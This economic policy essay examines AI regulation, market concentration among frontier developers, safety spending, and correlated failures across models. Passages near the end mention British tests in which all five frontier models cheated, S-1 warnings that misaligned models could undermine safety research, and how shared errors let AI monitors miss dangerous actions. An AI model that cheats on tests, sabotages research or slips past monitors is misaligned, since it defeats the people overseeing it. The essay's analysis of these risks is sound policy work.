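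Computing power is therefore still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is safe. The EU deals with this partly by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Warner's bill instead defines frontier models by their capabilities, which are closer to what matters. However, a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, and it would have a reason not to test the model's capabilities thoroughly.

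The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would require a regulator to review a threshold of 10^26 operations every two years and take advances in efficiency into account. But the regulator could only raise the threshold, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it. The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action.

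### Amodei's proposal and the charge of protecting incumbents

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the risks had become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency laws like SB 53. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

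The detailed proposal in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is milder than a deployment licence, because a developer that had met its obligations wouldn't need to wait for permission to release a model. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. After specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards, an agency could fine the developer, ban further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to sue first.

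OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The evaluator in that proposal couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner objects that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up couldn't comply with complex rules. This describes Anthropic's thresholds poorly, because a ten-person company would have to earn $500 million or spend $1 billion a year before the rules applied, and it could then afford independent testing.

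Amodei replied to the general charge in August, arguing that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help their challengers. He said these rules exempt smaller companies and would require less rigorous tests for models behind the frontier. But the claim that SB 53 completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue is too strong, because those that develop frontier models must still publish transparency reports. Amodei also argued that AI would concentrate power even without regulation, because models tend to improve with more computing power.

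The reply works well for small start-ups but less well for a challenger about to catch up. A $20 million test would cost 3.3% of revenue for a company with revenue of $600 million, but less than 0.1% for one with $30 billion. The tests would also become more rigorous just as the challenger began to threaten the leaders.

A regulator might reasonably demand more evidence from open-weight developers before they publish a model, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The Washington Examiner piece argues that restrictions on open-weight models would push business customers towards companies like Anthropic. That could happen even if the restrictions were justified.

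### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, offers some evidence on whether regulation favours large firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, measuring their audiences and connecting to social media. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

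One week after the law took effect, the number of ties between websites and vendors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher. Google and Facebook accounted for the overall increase.

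The evidence that the law caused the immediate changes is fairly convincing, because three quarters of the drop in ties came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, and vendor use had been growing for years before the law. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have realised they could ignore some of the rules. A strictly enforced law might have had a longer effect.

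The increase came from websites' choice of vendors, and websites may have seen large vendors as legally safer. An exemption for small AI developers might not prevent a similar effect. A hospital or bank could still prefer a model that had passed an official test, even if the law didn't require a smaller rival to take it. Small developers could volunteer for the test, but they would have to pay for it.

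*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives a more alarming estimate. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

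Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused a third of apps to leave Google's store. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at around the same time, and 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, roughly as many as in the period before. The estimate of a third is therefore probably much too high. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to the removal of old ones, although Google had also changed how it reviewed apps and ranked them in searches, which may have contributed.

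The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, so these studies test the charge against regulation better than they test Amodei's reply. They make it plausible that a rule without exemptions favours large firms, at least for a while, but they don't show what would have happened if the law had exempted every company with revenue below $500 million.

### What a rule adds to the cost of computing power

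For a company trying to join the leaders, chips cost far more than the paperwork. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five leading American developers, equivalent to about 620,000 H100 chips. Even at a low price of $10,000 each, that many H100s would cost $6.2 billion, more than 300 times the $20 million in the example.

The *FRONTIER Act* would set developers' duties according to their compute, revenue and AI development spending. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and yearly audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. If compliance cost $20 million a year,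 it would equal at most 6% of AI development spending in the middle group and 0.6% in the top group.

These thresholds have flaws too. A laboratory that spent $10 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest group. The spending total also includes security and evaluation, so a developer just below a threshold could avoid extra duties by cutting its safety work.

Waiting for approval could be a much bigger barrier than paying for tests. A newcomer that spends $4 billion a year and waits three months for a licence needs another $1 billion before its first model earns anything. An established developer can keep selling its previous model in the meantime. Investors would also face the risk that the regulator refuses the licence after the company has spent the money. Slow or unpredictable licensing could therefore deter newcomers even if applications were free.

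Compliance costs matter more at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. An H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about seven million hours to reach it. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $14 million, so a $20 million compliance bill would exceed the cost of the final training run. Experiments, data and staff would add to the cost of the model. A revenue exemption like California's would remove most of this barrier, but it would also lighten the duties of a small company that had trained a dangerous model cheaply.

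## Whether market power pays for safety

A $20 million compliance bill is a much greater burden for a poor developer than for a rich one. Safety work that no law requires also costs money, and another argument for having few developers is that those facing little competition can earn higher profits and spend some of them on security, safety research and longer tests. They also have more to lose from a disaster, because it would end their profits.

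The argument is that market power gives a company both the money to spend on safety and a reason to spend it. But a company with plenty of money may have no such reason, and one that worries about a disaster may be unable to afford the precautions.

### What rents could buy

Rents probably improve safety most when a company is close to running out of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can go bankrupt because its profits are too low or because it owes damages for an accident. If low profits are the bigger threat, every dollar spent on precautions brings bankruptcy closer, so the firm takes too little care. If accidents are the bigger threat, it may take more care than is efficient. Rents could therefore lead a struggling developer to take more care, because low profits would be less likely to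 bankrupt it.

A large developer can also spread the cost of safety research over more customers. Suppose a project costs $500 million and makes customers willing to pay 1% more for a year. A developer with $60 billion in yearly revenue would gain $600 million, so it would fund the project. If three developers split these customers equally, each would gain only $200 million, so none would fund it alone. But they could fund it together for about $167 million each without merging.

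The evidence is mixed on whether firms in concentrated industries invest more in this kind of work. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that such firms spent more on controlling pollution, but Simon and Prince contradicted this in 2016.

### Captive customers

A company whose customers can't easily leave has less reason to give them a good product. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A monopolist that charges everyone the same price pays attention to the customers closest to leaving, because they determine how much it can charge. But the public benefit of better quality depends on what it is worth to all customers.

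Suppose a monopolist has 100 customers and could add a safety feature for $500. Ninety of them value the feature at $10 each, but the ten who are about to leave value it at only $2 each. If the monopolist wants to keep them all, it can raise its price by only $2, which brings in $200. The monopolist therefore leaves the feature out, even though customers value the feature at $920 in total. If the ten customers who are about to leave cared more about safety than the rest, the monopolist might provide too much of it instead.

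AI customers plausibly fit the first pattern. A hospital that has built its systems around one model probably cares a lot about reliability but can't switch quickly, while a casual user who would cancel over a price rise may care much less.

Market power both increases and reduces a developer's fear of losing customers. It makes each customer more profitable, so the developer loses more if its reputation is damaged. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews theoretical work in which reputation becomes a weaker incentive for safety as competition increases. But a company loses little from a bad reputation if its customers have nowhere else to go.

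Both effects depend on customers being able to tell which product is safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that most can, because even the people who build neural networks find it hard to explain the networks' decisions. Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of others. For example, faulty brakes can injure not only the driver but also a pedestrian who had no say in the choice of car.

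### A $1 trillion company and a $50 trillion harm

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but they can't collect more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion, including its expected future profits, causes a catastrophe that does $50 trillion of harm. Its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion, or 2% of the harm.

Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of the catastrophe by 1 percentage point. It would be worth $500 billion to society (1% of $50 trillion) but only $10 billion to the developer (1% of $1 trillion). The table shows how this changes with the developer's value.

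| Value of the developer | Share of the harm it bears | Most it would pay for the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.2% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 2% | $10 billion |
| $2 trillion | 4% | $20 billion |
| $10 trillion | 20% | $100 billion |

A more valuable developer has a stronger incentive to buy the precaution. If it costs $5 billion, the $1 trillion company would buy it but the $100 billion company wouldn't. If it costs $50 billion, neither would buy it, nor would a $2 trillion company formed by merging two $1 trillion ones. Even the $10 trillion company would refuse to pay $200 billion for it, although it is worth $500 billion to society.

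*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides good evidence that firms with more to lose are more careful in practice. It studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs by going bankrupt. After the rule, small firms did less environmental damage and produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. However, a large oil company can pay for the damage from an abandoned well, while no AI developer could pay for a $50 trillion catastrophe.

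The gap may be even wider if investors expect a rescue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help. With only two or three developers, each would be harder to replace, so the government would have more reason to save it. And if a catastrophe permanently took control away from people, there might be no courts left to award damages.

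The people who run these companies would suffer in a catastrophe too, and many of them care about others. Askell and colleagues describe a purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, says the company must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty lets Anthropic's directors spend more on safety than a profit-seeking company would. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so people outside the company can't make the directors spend more.

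### What happened with banks

Banking is the industry in which economists have most thoroughly tested the idea that protected profits make firms careful. Like AI developers, banks take risks at other people's expense. When a bank fails, deposit insurance or the taxpayer covers much of the loss.

Suppose a bank can earn a safe profit of 5, or gamble on an even chance of earning 20 or failing with nothing. If it expects no later profits, it gambles, because the gamble is worth 10 on average. But suppose the law protects it from competitors, so its future profits are worth 30 if it survives. Playing safe is then worth 5 + 30 = 35, and gambling is worth half of 20 + 30, or 25. The bank plays safe whenever its future profits are worth more than 10.

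Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that increased competition helps explain the wave of American bank failures in the 1980s. It had reduced the value of a banking licence, so banks had less to lose if they failed. Among large banks, those with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on big uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

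Future profits restrain a bank less when the gamble has a bigger prize. If a successful gamble paid 60 instead of 20, the bank would play safe only if its future profits were worth more than 50. Similarly, future profits are a weaker restraint on a developer that expects an enormous reward for being first.

Boyd and De Nicoló reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), because they also considered what borrowers do. A bank with market power charges more for loans. Businesses then keep less of the profit from a safe project, so they choose riskier projects that pay more when they succeed, and they default more often. In this model, competition makes banks safer. Something similar could happen in AI if a business paid so much for its agents that it employed fewer people to supervise them.

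In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined this with another effect. When competition lowers interest rates, fewer borrowers default, but banks also earn less from those who repay, and they need that income to cover their losses. An extra competitor makes failure less likely when there are very few banks, because the drop in defaults matters more, but makes it more likely when there are many, because the lost income matters more. The relation between the number of banks and the risk of failure is therefore often U-shaped.

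Nobody knows whether such a curve applies to AI developers or, if it does, which side of it three developers would be on. The income effect depends on interest from repaid loans covering the losses on failed ones, so it disappears if every loan fails at once. Rents could likewise help a developer survive lawsuits and expensive mistakes, but they wouldn't help anyone survive a catastrophe.

The evidence on banks is inconclusive too. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016), Zigraiova and Havranek collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on stability was close to zero. In *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (2013), Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina found that concentration had no effect on the share of bad business loans at Spanish banks, but that banks with more power over their loan prices had a smaller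 share. The loan-pricing result supports Keeley, though the two results together suggest that the number of firms is a poor measure of their market power.

### Airlines, inspection stations and hospitals

Studies of airlines provide more direct evidence about safety. Nancy Rose compared the finances and accident records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). Airlines with lower operating margins tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and this relationship was strongest for smaller carriers.

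Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents fits the argument that companies short of money neglect safety, but bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. The finding is also about profits, not the number of airlines. American accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, even though competition increased.

Competition did more obvious damage at vehicle inspection stations. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and the state caps the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that fails them risks losing them to a more lenient one.

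The study may be more relevant to AI evaluators than to developers. If developers could choose among competing private testers, the testers would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages did. Having fewer developers wouldn't help, because each tester would then depend more on each client. Having a regulator assign the testers would be better.

Competition can also improve safety when customers want it, as hospital patients do. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Kessler and McClellan studied older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had had heart attacks. By 1991, patients in the most concentrated hospital markets were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the least concentrated ones, a relative difference of about 4%.

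The effect seems to depend on how hospitals compete. In England in the 1990s, hospitals could compete on price as well as quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that death rates after heart attacks were higher where competition was stronger. Hospitals there had shortened their waiting times, which buyers could easily see, but had apparently let care that buyers couldn't judge get worse. After a reform in 2006, hospitals competed for patients at fixed prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that competition then saved lives without raising costs.

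AI developers compete on price, speed and test scores, all of which customers can see. The chance that a model will one day escape control is much harder to see, so English hospital competition in the 1990s is probably the more relevant precedent. Regulators can't fix the price of AI as easily as the price of a hip operation, but they could publish comparable safety results, which would let customers compare developers on safety as hospital buyers could compare waiting times.

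### Do frontier developers earn rents?

Developers aren't guaranteed rents just because there are few of them. In the pricing model used earlier for cartels, even two firms push prices down to cost if they have no agreement.

Anthropic's accounts show fast growth but modest profits. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. Operating expenses grew faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning a profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blames computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

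Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. That was about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, a noticeable but not ruinous amount.

Business customers don't seem very captive either. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) uses payment data from more than 70,000 businesses on its spending software. Of those that pay for Anthropic or OpenAI, 52% pay for both. The share using Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July, enough to overtake OpenAI. Customers with accounts at two developers can move much of their work from one to the other fairly easily.

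The price of a given level of performance is also far lower than it was a year or two ago. Better methods and chips could lower prices even without much competition, and customers who want the newest model still pay far more. But if the leading developers had strong market power, they could presumably have kept more of the savings.

A developer with low profits may still be earning rents. It could earn a lot from its existing models and spend it all on training the next ones, hoping to earn more later. Suppliers of scarce computing power may also be taking part of what Anthropic would otherwise earn. In both cases the market generates rents, but they don't pay for safety.

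Anthropic can pay for safety without rents from market power. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of this money is already committed, because Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. But it could clearly afford more safety researchers if it wanted them.

Anthropic's incentive to pay for safety is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the filing, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. Investors who bought shares expecting its AI to do this may not want their money spent on slowing that work down.

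### What developers spend on safety

Little is known about how much any developer spends on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the few published figures, Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. Research and development compute doesn't include the compute that serves customers, so if research and development used half of Anthropic's chips, safety work would use about 3% of all its chips. The estimate covers only one week and leaves out salaries, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

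Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow what happens inside developers. The company says it will let outside evaluators monitor the figures. It is not currently possible to check whether more profitable developers spend more on safety, but it would be if every developer published these figures using the same definitions.

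OpenAI's best-known promise shows why figures for actual use matter. In July 2023, it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following year, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. A lack of money probably didn't cause the shortfall, since the company was growing quickly and raising billions of dollars.

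When chips are scarce, a developer has to take extra compute for safety from its customers or from its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a regulator that limits how much service customers can lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Taking compute from research gives safety work more time, but it also delays the better services that more advanced AI would give customers. If those future services are valuable enough, taking compute from today's customers loses less value.

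In Gan's model, taking compute for safety work only from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower, when most of the safety work is done early. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than 1 additional percentage point.

Market power could make this easier. A developer whose customers have no alternative can give them slower service and keep most of them, while one whose customers already pay for a rival's model would lose business within days. But the developer could also put the chips freed by slower service into capability research. In Gan's model, the regulator makes sure they go to safety.

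## Shared faults, key people and the variety of safety methods

Even a developer that spends heavily on safety can release a system with a hidden fault. The damage depends partly on what else fails at the same time. A hospital whose AI model proves dangerous can switch to another company's model, unless that one has the same fault. Having several developers should therefore protect people against common-cause failure, but only if the developers' systems, leaders and safety methods differ.

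### How one fault defeats two backups

Reactor engineers have dealt with shared faults for decades. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 0.01% of emergencies. But a flood, a bad batch of parts or a maintenance mistake could disable both at once.

The beta-factor model, which dates from 1974, describes this with one number, $\beta$, the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, found 20 versions of it. If each pump fails with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is about

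$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, the shared causes contribute 0.1% and the independent failures only 0.008%. The pumps fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third pump of the same kind only lowers the total from 0.108% to 0.100%, while making the two pumps less alike, so that $\beta$ falls to 5%, lowers it to about 0.06%.

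The model works best for pairs of components. Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that it makes larger groups look less reliable than they are, because a shared cause doesn't always disable every component. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that nuclear risk assessments now mostly use more detailed models.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of what happens when the world relies on very few AI models. Suppose users divide equally among the available models, each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and a tenth of that chance comes from causes that affect every model.

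| Models in use | Chance that some users are affected | Chance that all users are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 0.10% |

Each user faces a 1% risk in every row. Adding a second model makes a total failure about nine times less likely. The next eight make almost no difference to that likelihood, but they make partial failures much more common. Accepting more partial failures to make a total failure less likely makes sense if society can cope with losing one model but not with losing all of them. It is a bad trade if a single failure could be irreversible, as with loss of control.

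Extra models also make it easier to switch after a partial failure. If one of two models fails, the other developer needs twice its usual computing capacity to serve everyone, whereas with ten models, the other nine developers each need only 11% more.

### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many couldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

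The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike had plenty of competitors, and each customer had made a sensible choice of supplier, but nobody was responsible for checking how many critical services had chosen the same one. Having ten AI developers would likewise provide little protection against a shared fault if most hospitals and power companies picked the same model.

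Releasing updates in stages is a cheaper precaution than having more suppliers. A company can send an update to a small group of machines first and check for problems before sending it to the rest, as CrowdStrike decided to do after the outage. AI developers can release new models in stages too, however many developers there are. But a hidden flaw in a model could go unnoticed at every stage, unlike a computer crash, which is obvious within minutes.

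### When everyone picks the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many people or firms rely on the same algorithm for their decisions. The usual worry is a rare shock that the algorithm can't handle. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Using its own judgement, a firm puts the best one first 57% of the time. An algorithm does so 60% of the time, but it gives both firms the same list. With a standard model of ranking errors, the average value of a firm's hire is as follows:

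| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they get 1.236 each, slightly less than the 1.241 they would each get if neither did. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a good candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a firm that made its own list might have.

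The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The incentive is more worrying for AI, because a hospital that picks the most accurate model has no reason to consider that every other hospital is picking it too.

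Harm can also fall repeatedly on the same people, as when every employer rejects the same applicant. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), asked whether sharing algorithms or their components leads to this. Separate companies' products could share training data or an underlying model, and so could fail together even if they look different to the customer.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

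In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the available models are, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In the larger collection, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

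Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points in the smaller collection and seven in the larger one. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes tended to be, even if different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one only with other developers' models of similar ability.

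In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms each use a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, it would have been 0.3%. (Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the models may have been right to agree about them.)

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

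Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges. With $n$ judges and an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. At the same correlation, two would be worth 1.3, ten would be worth 1.7, and any larger number would be worth at most 1.8. So if frontier developers keep producing models this similar, going from three developers to ten would add very little independence.

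The results for other tasks vary. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 questions and a different measure of error, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Wrong answer keys may explain some of the similarity elsewhere, because accurate models will agree with each other when the official answer is mistaken.

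These tests are evidence against assuming that separate companies produce independent systems, but they don't measure the chance that two models would escape control together. A model can misjudge an essay without being dangerous. The British tests in which all five frontier models cheated are also evidence against assuming independence.

### Models that check other models

Shared mistakes matter most when people use one AI system to supervise another. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. A fault in one model could then pass to its successors and weaken the research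 meant to find it.

Checking a model with another developer's model should help, but less than one might expect. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

Suppose two monitors each miss 8% of dangerous actions, roughly the error rate of the three frontier judges. If their mistakes were independent, 0.6% of dangerous actions would be missed by both monitors, compared with 4.8% if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56.

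A frontier monitor could catch more dangerous actions when paired with a weaker but less similar model than with another frontier monitor. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, small open-weight models were wrong about 34% of the time, but the correlation between their errors and those of frontier models was only 0.07. A frontier monitor paired with such a model would miss about 3.6% of dangerous actions, fewer than two frontier monitors would. The mixed pair would also raise many more false alarms, and the tests involved judging pairs of answers, which isn't the same task as monitoring an agent. Still, the result suggests that a few frontier developers and many smaller ones could provide more independent checks than a larger number of nearly identical frontier developers.

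### A handful of people in charge

Developers can also fail because of what happens to their leaders. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

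During those five days, the board also asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to press reports. Amodei declined. Had he accepted, a dispute among a few directors could have turned two of the leading developers into one, without any regulator or voter deciding it was a good idea. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic that weekend, which was possible only because Anthropic was still a separate company.

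OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep the staff. With fewer developers, employees have fewer other places to work, which strengthens whoever controls the company. That would help a cautious board facing a reckless executive, but it would also make it harder for worried employees to leave a reckless company and keep working on frontier safety.

Anthropic has given its founders unusually secure control. According to its filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders can give away 98% of their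 ordinary shares and keep their say.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. One of its five seats is empty, and its members include a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

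This arrangement could protect safety work from shareholders who want faster growth. It also makes Anthropic's caution depend heavily on seven people, who could change their minds, fall out or leave. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports an interview in which Amodei spoke of "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies".

How much this matters depends on how many similar companies there are. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance each year of a leadership crisis that badly weakens its safety work, and that the crises are independent.

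| Chance in a year that a crisis affects | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer | 19% | 65% |
| At least half of them | 19% | 0.2% |
| All of them | 1% | Almost zero |

With only two frontier developers, a crisis is less likely to happen at any of them, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that a single careless developer could cause. But any crisis affects half the frontier, which raises the risks that a good alternative developer would reduce. Customers may have no careful developer to switch to, half the industry's safety research may stop at once, and an agreement between the two may lose one of its only members. Even if no leader deliberately abuses their control over so much of the frontier, one person's bad judgement does more damage.

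It is also optimistic to assume that crises at different developers would be independent. Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting the company that became SpaceXAI. Leaders with similar backgrounds may share blind spots, and a fall in investment could put all their companies under pressure in the same year.

### Three attempts at the same problem

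Since nobody knows which safety method will work on much more capable AI, it may be wise to try several at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) found that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. AI safety fits the first two conditions well, but it fits the third only for methods that researchers can test on small models.

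Suppose there are three methods, each with a 30% chance of working. If their chances are independent, at least one works with probability

$$1-0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

Now suppose that all three methods depend on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, for instance that people can recognise when a very capable model is lying. If the assumption is true, each method has a 60% chance of working, and if it is false, none works. Each method still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47%. If the three teams all try the same method, and it works either for everyone or for nobody, the chance is only 30%.

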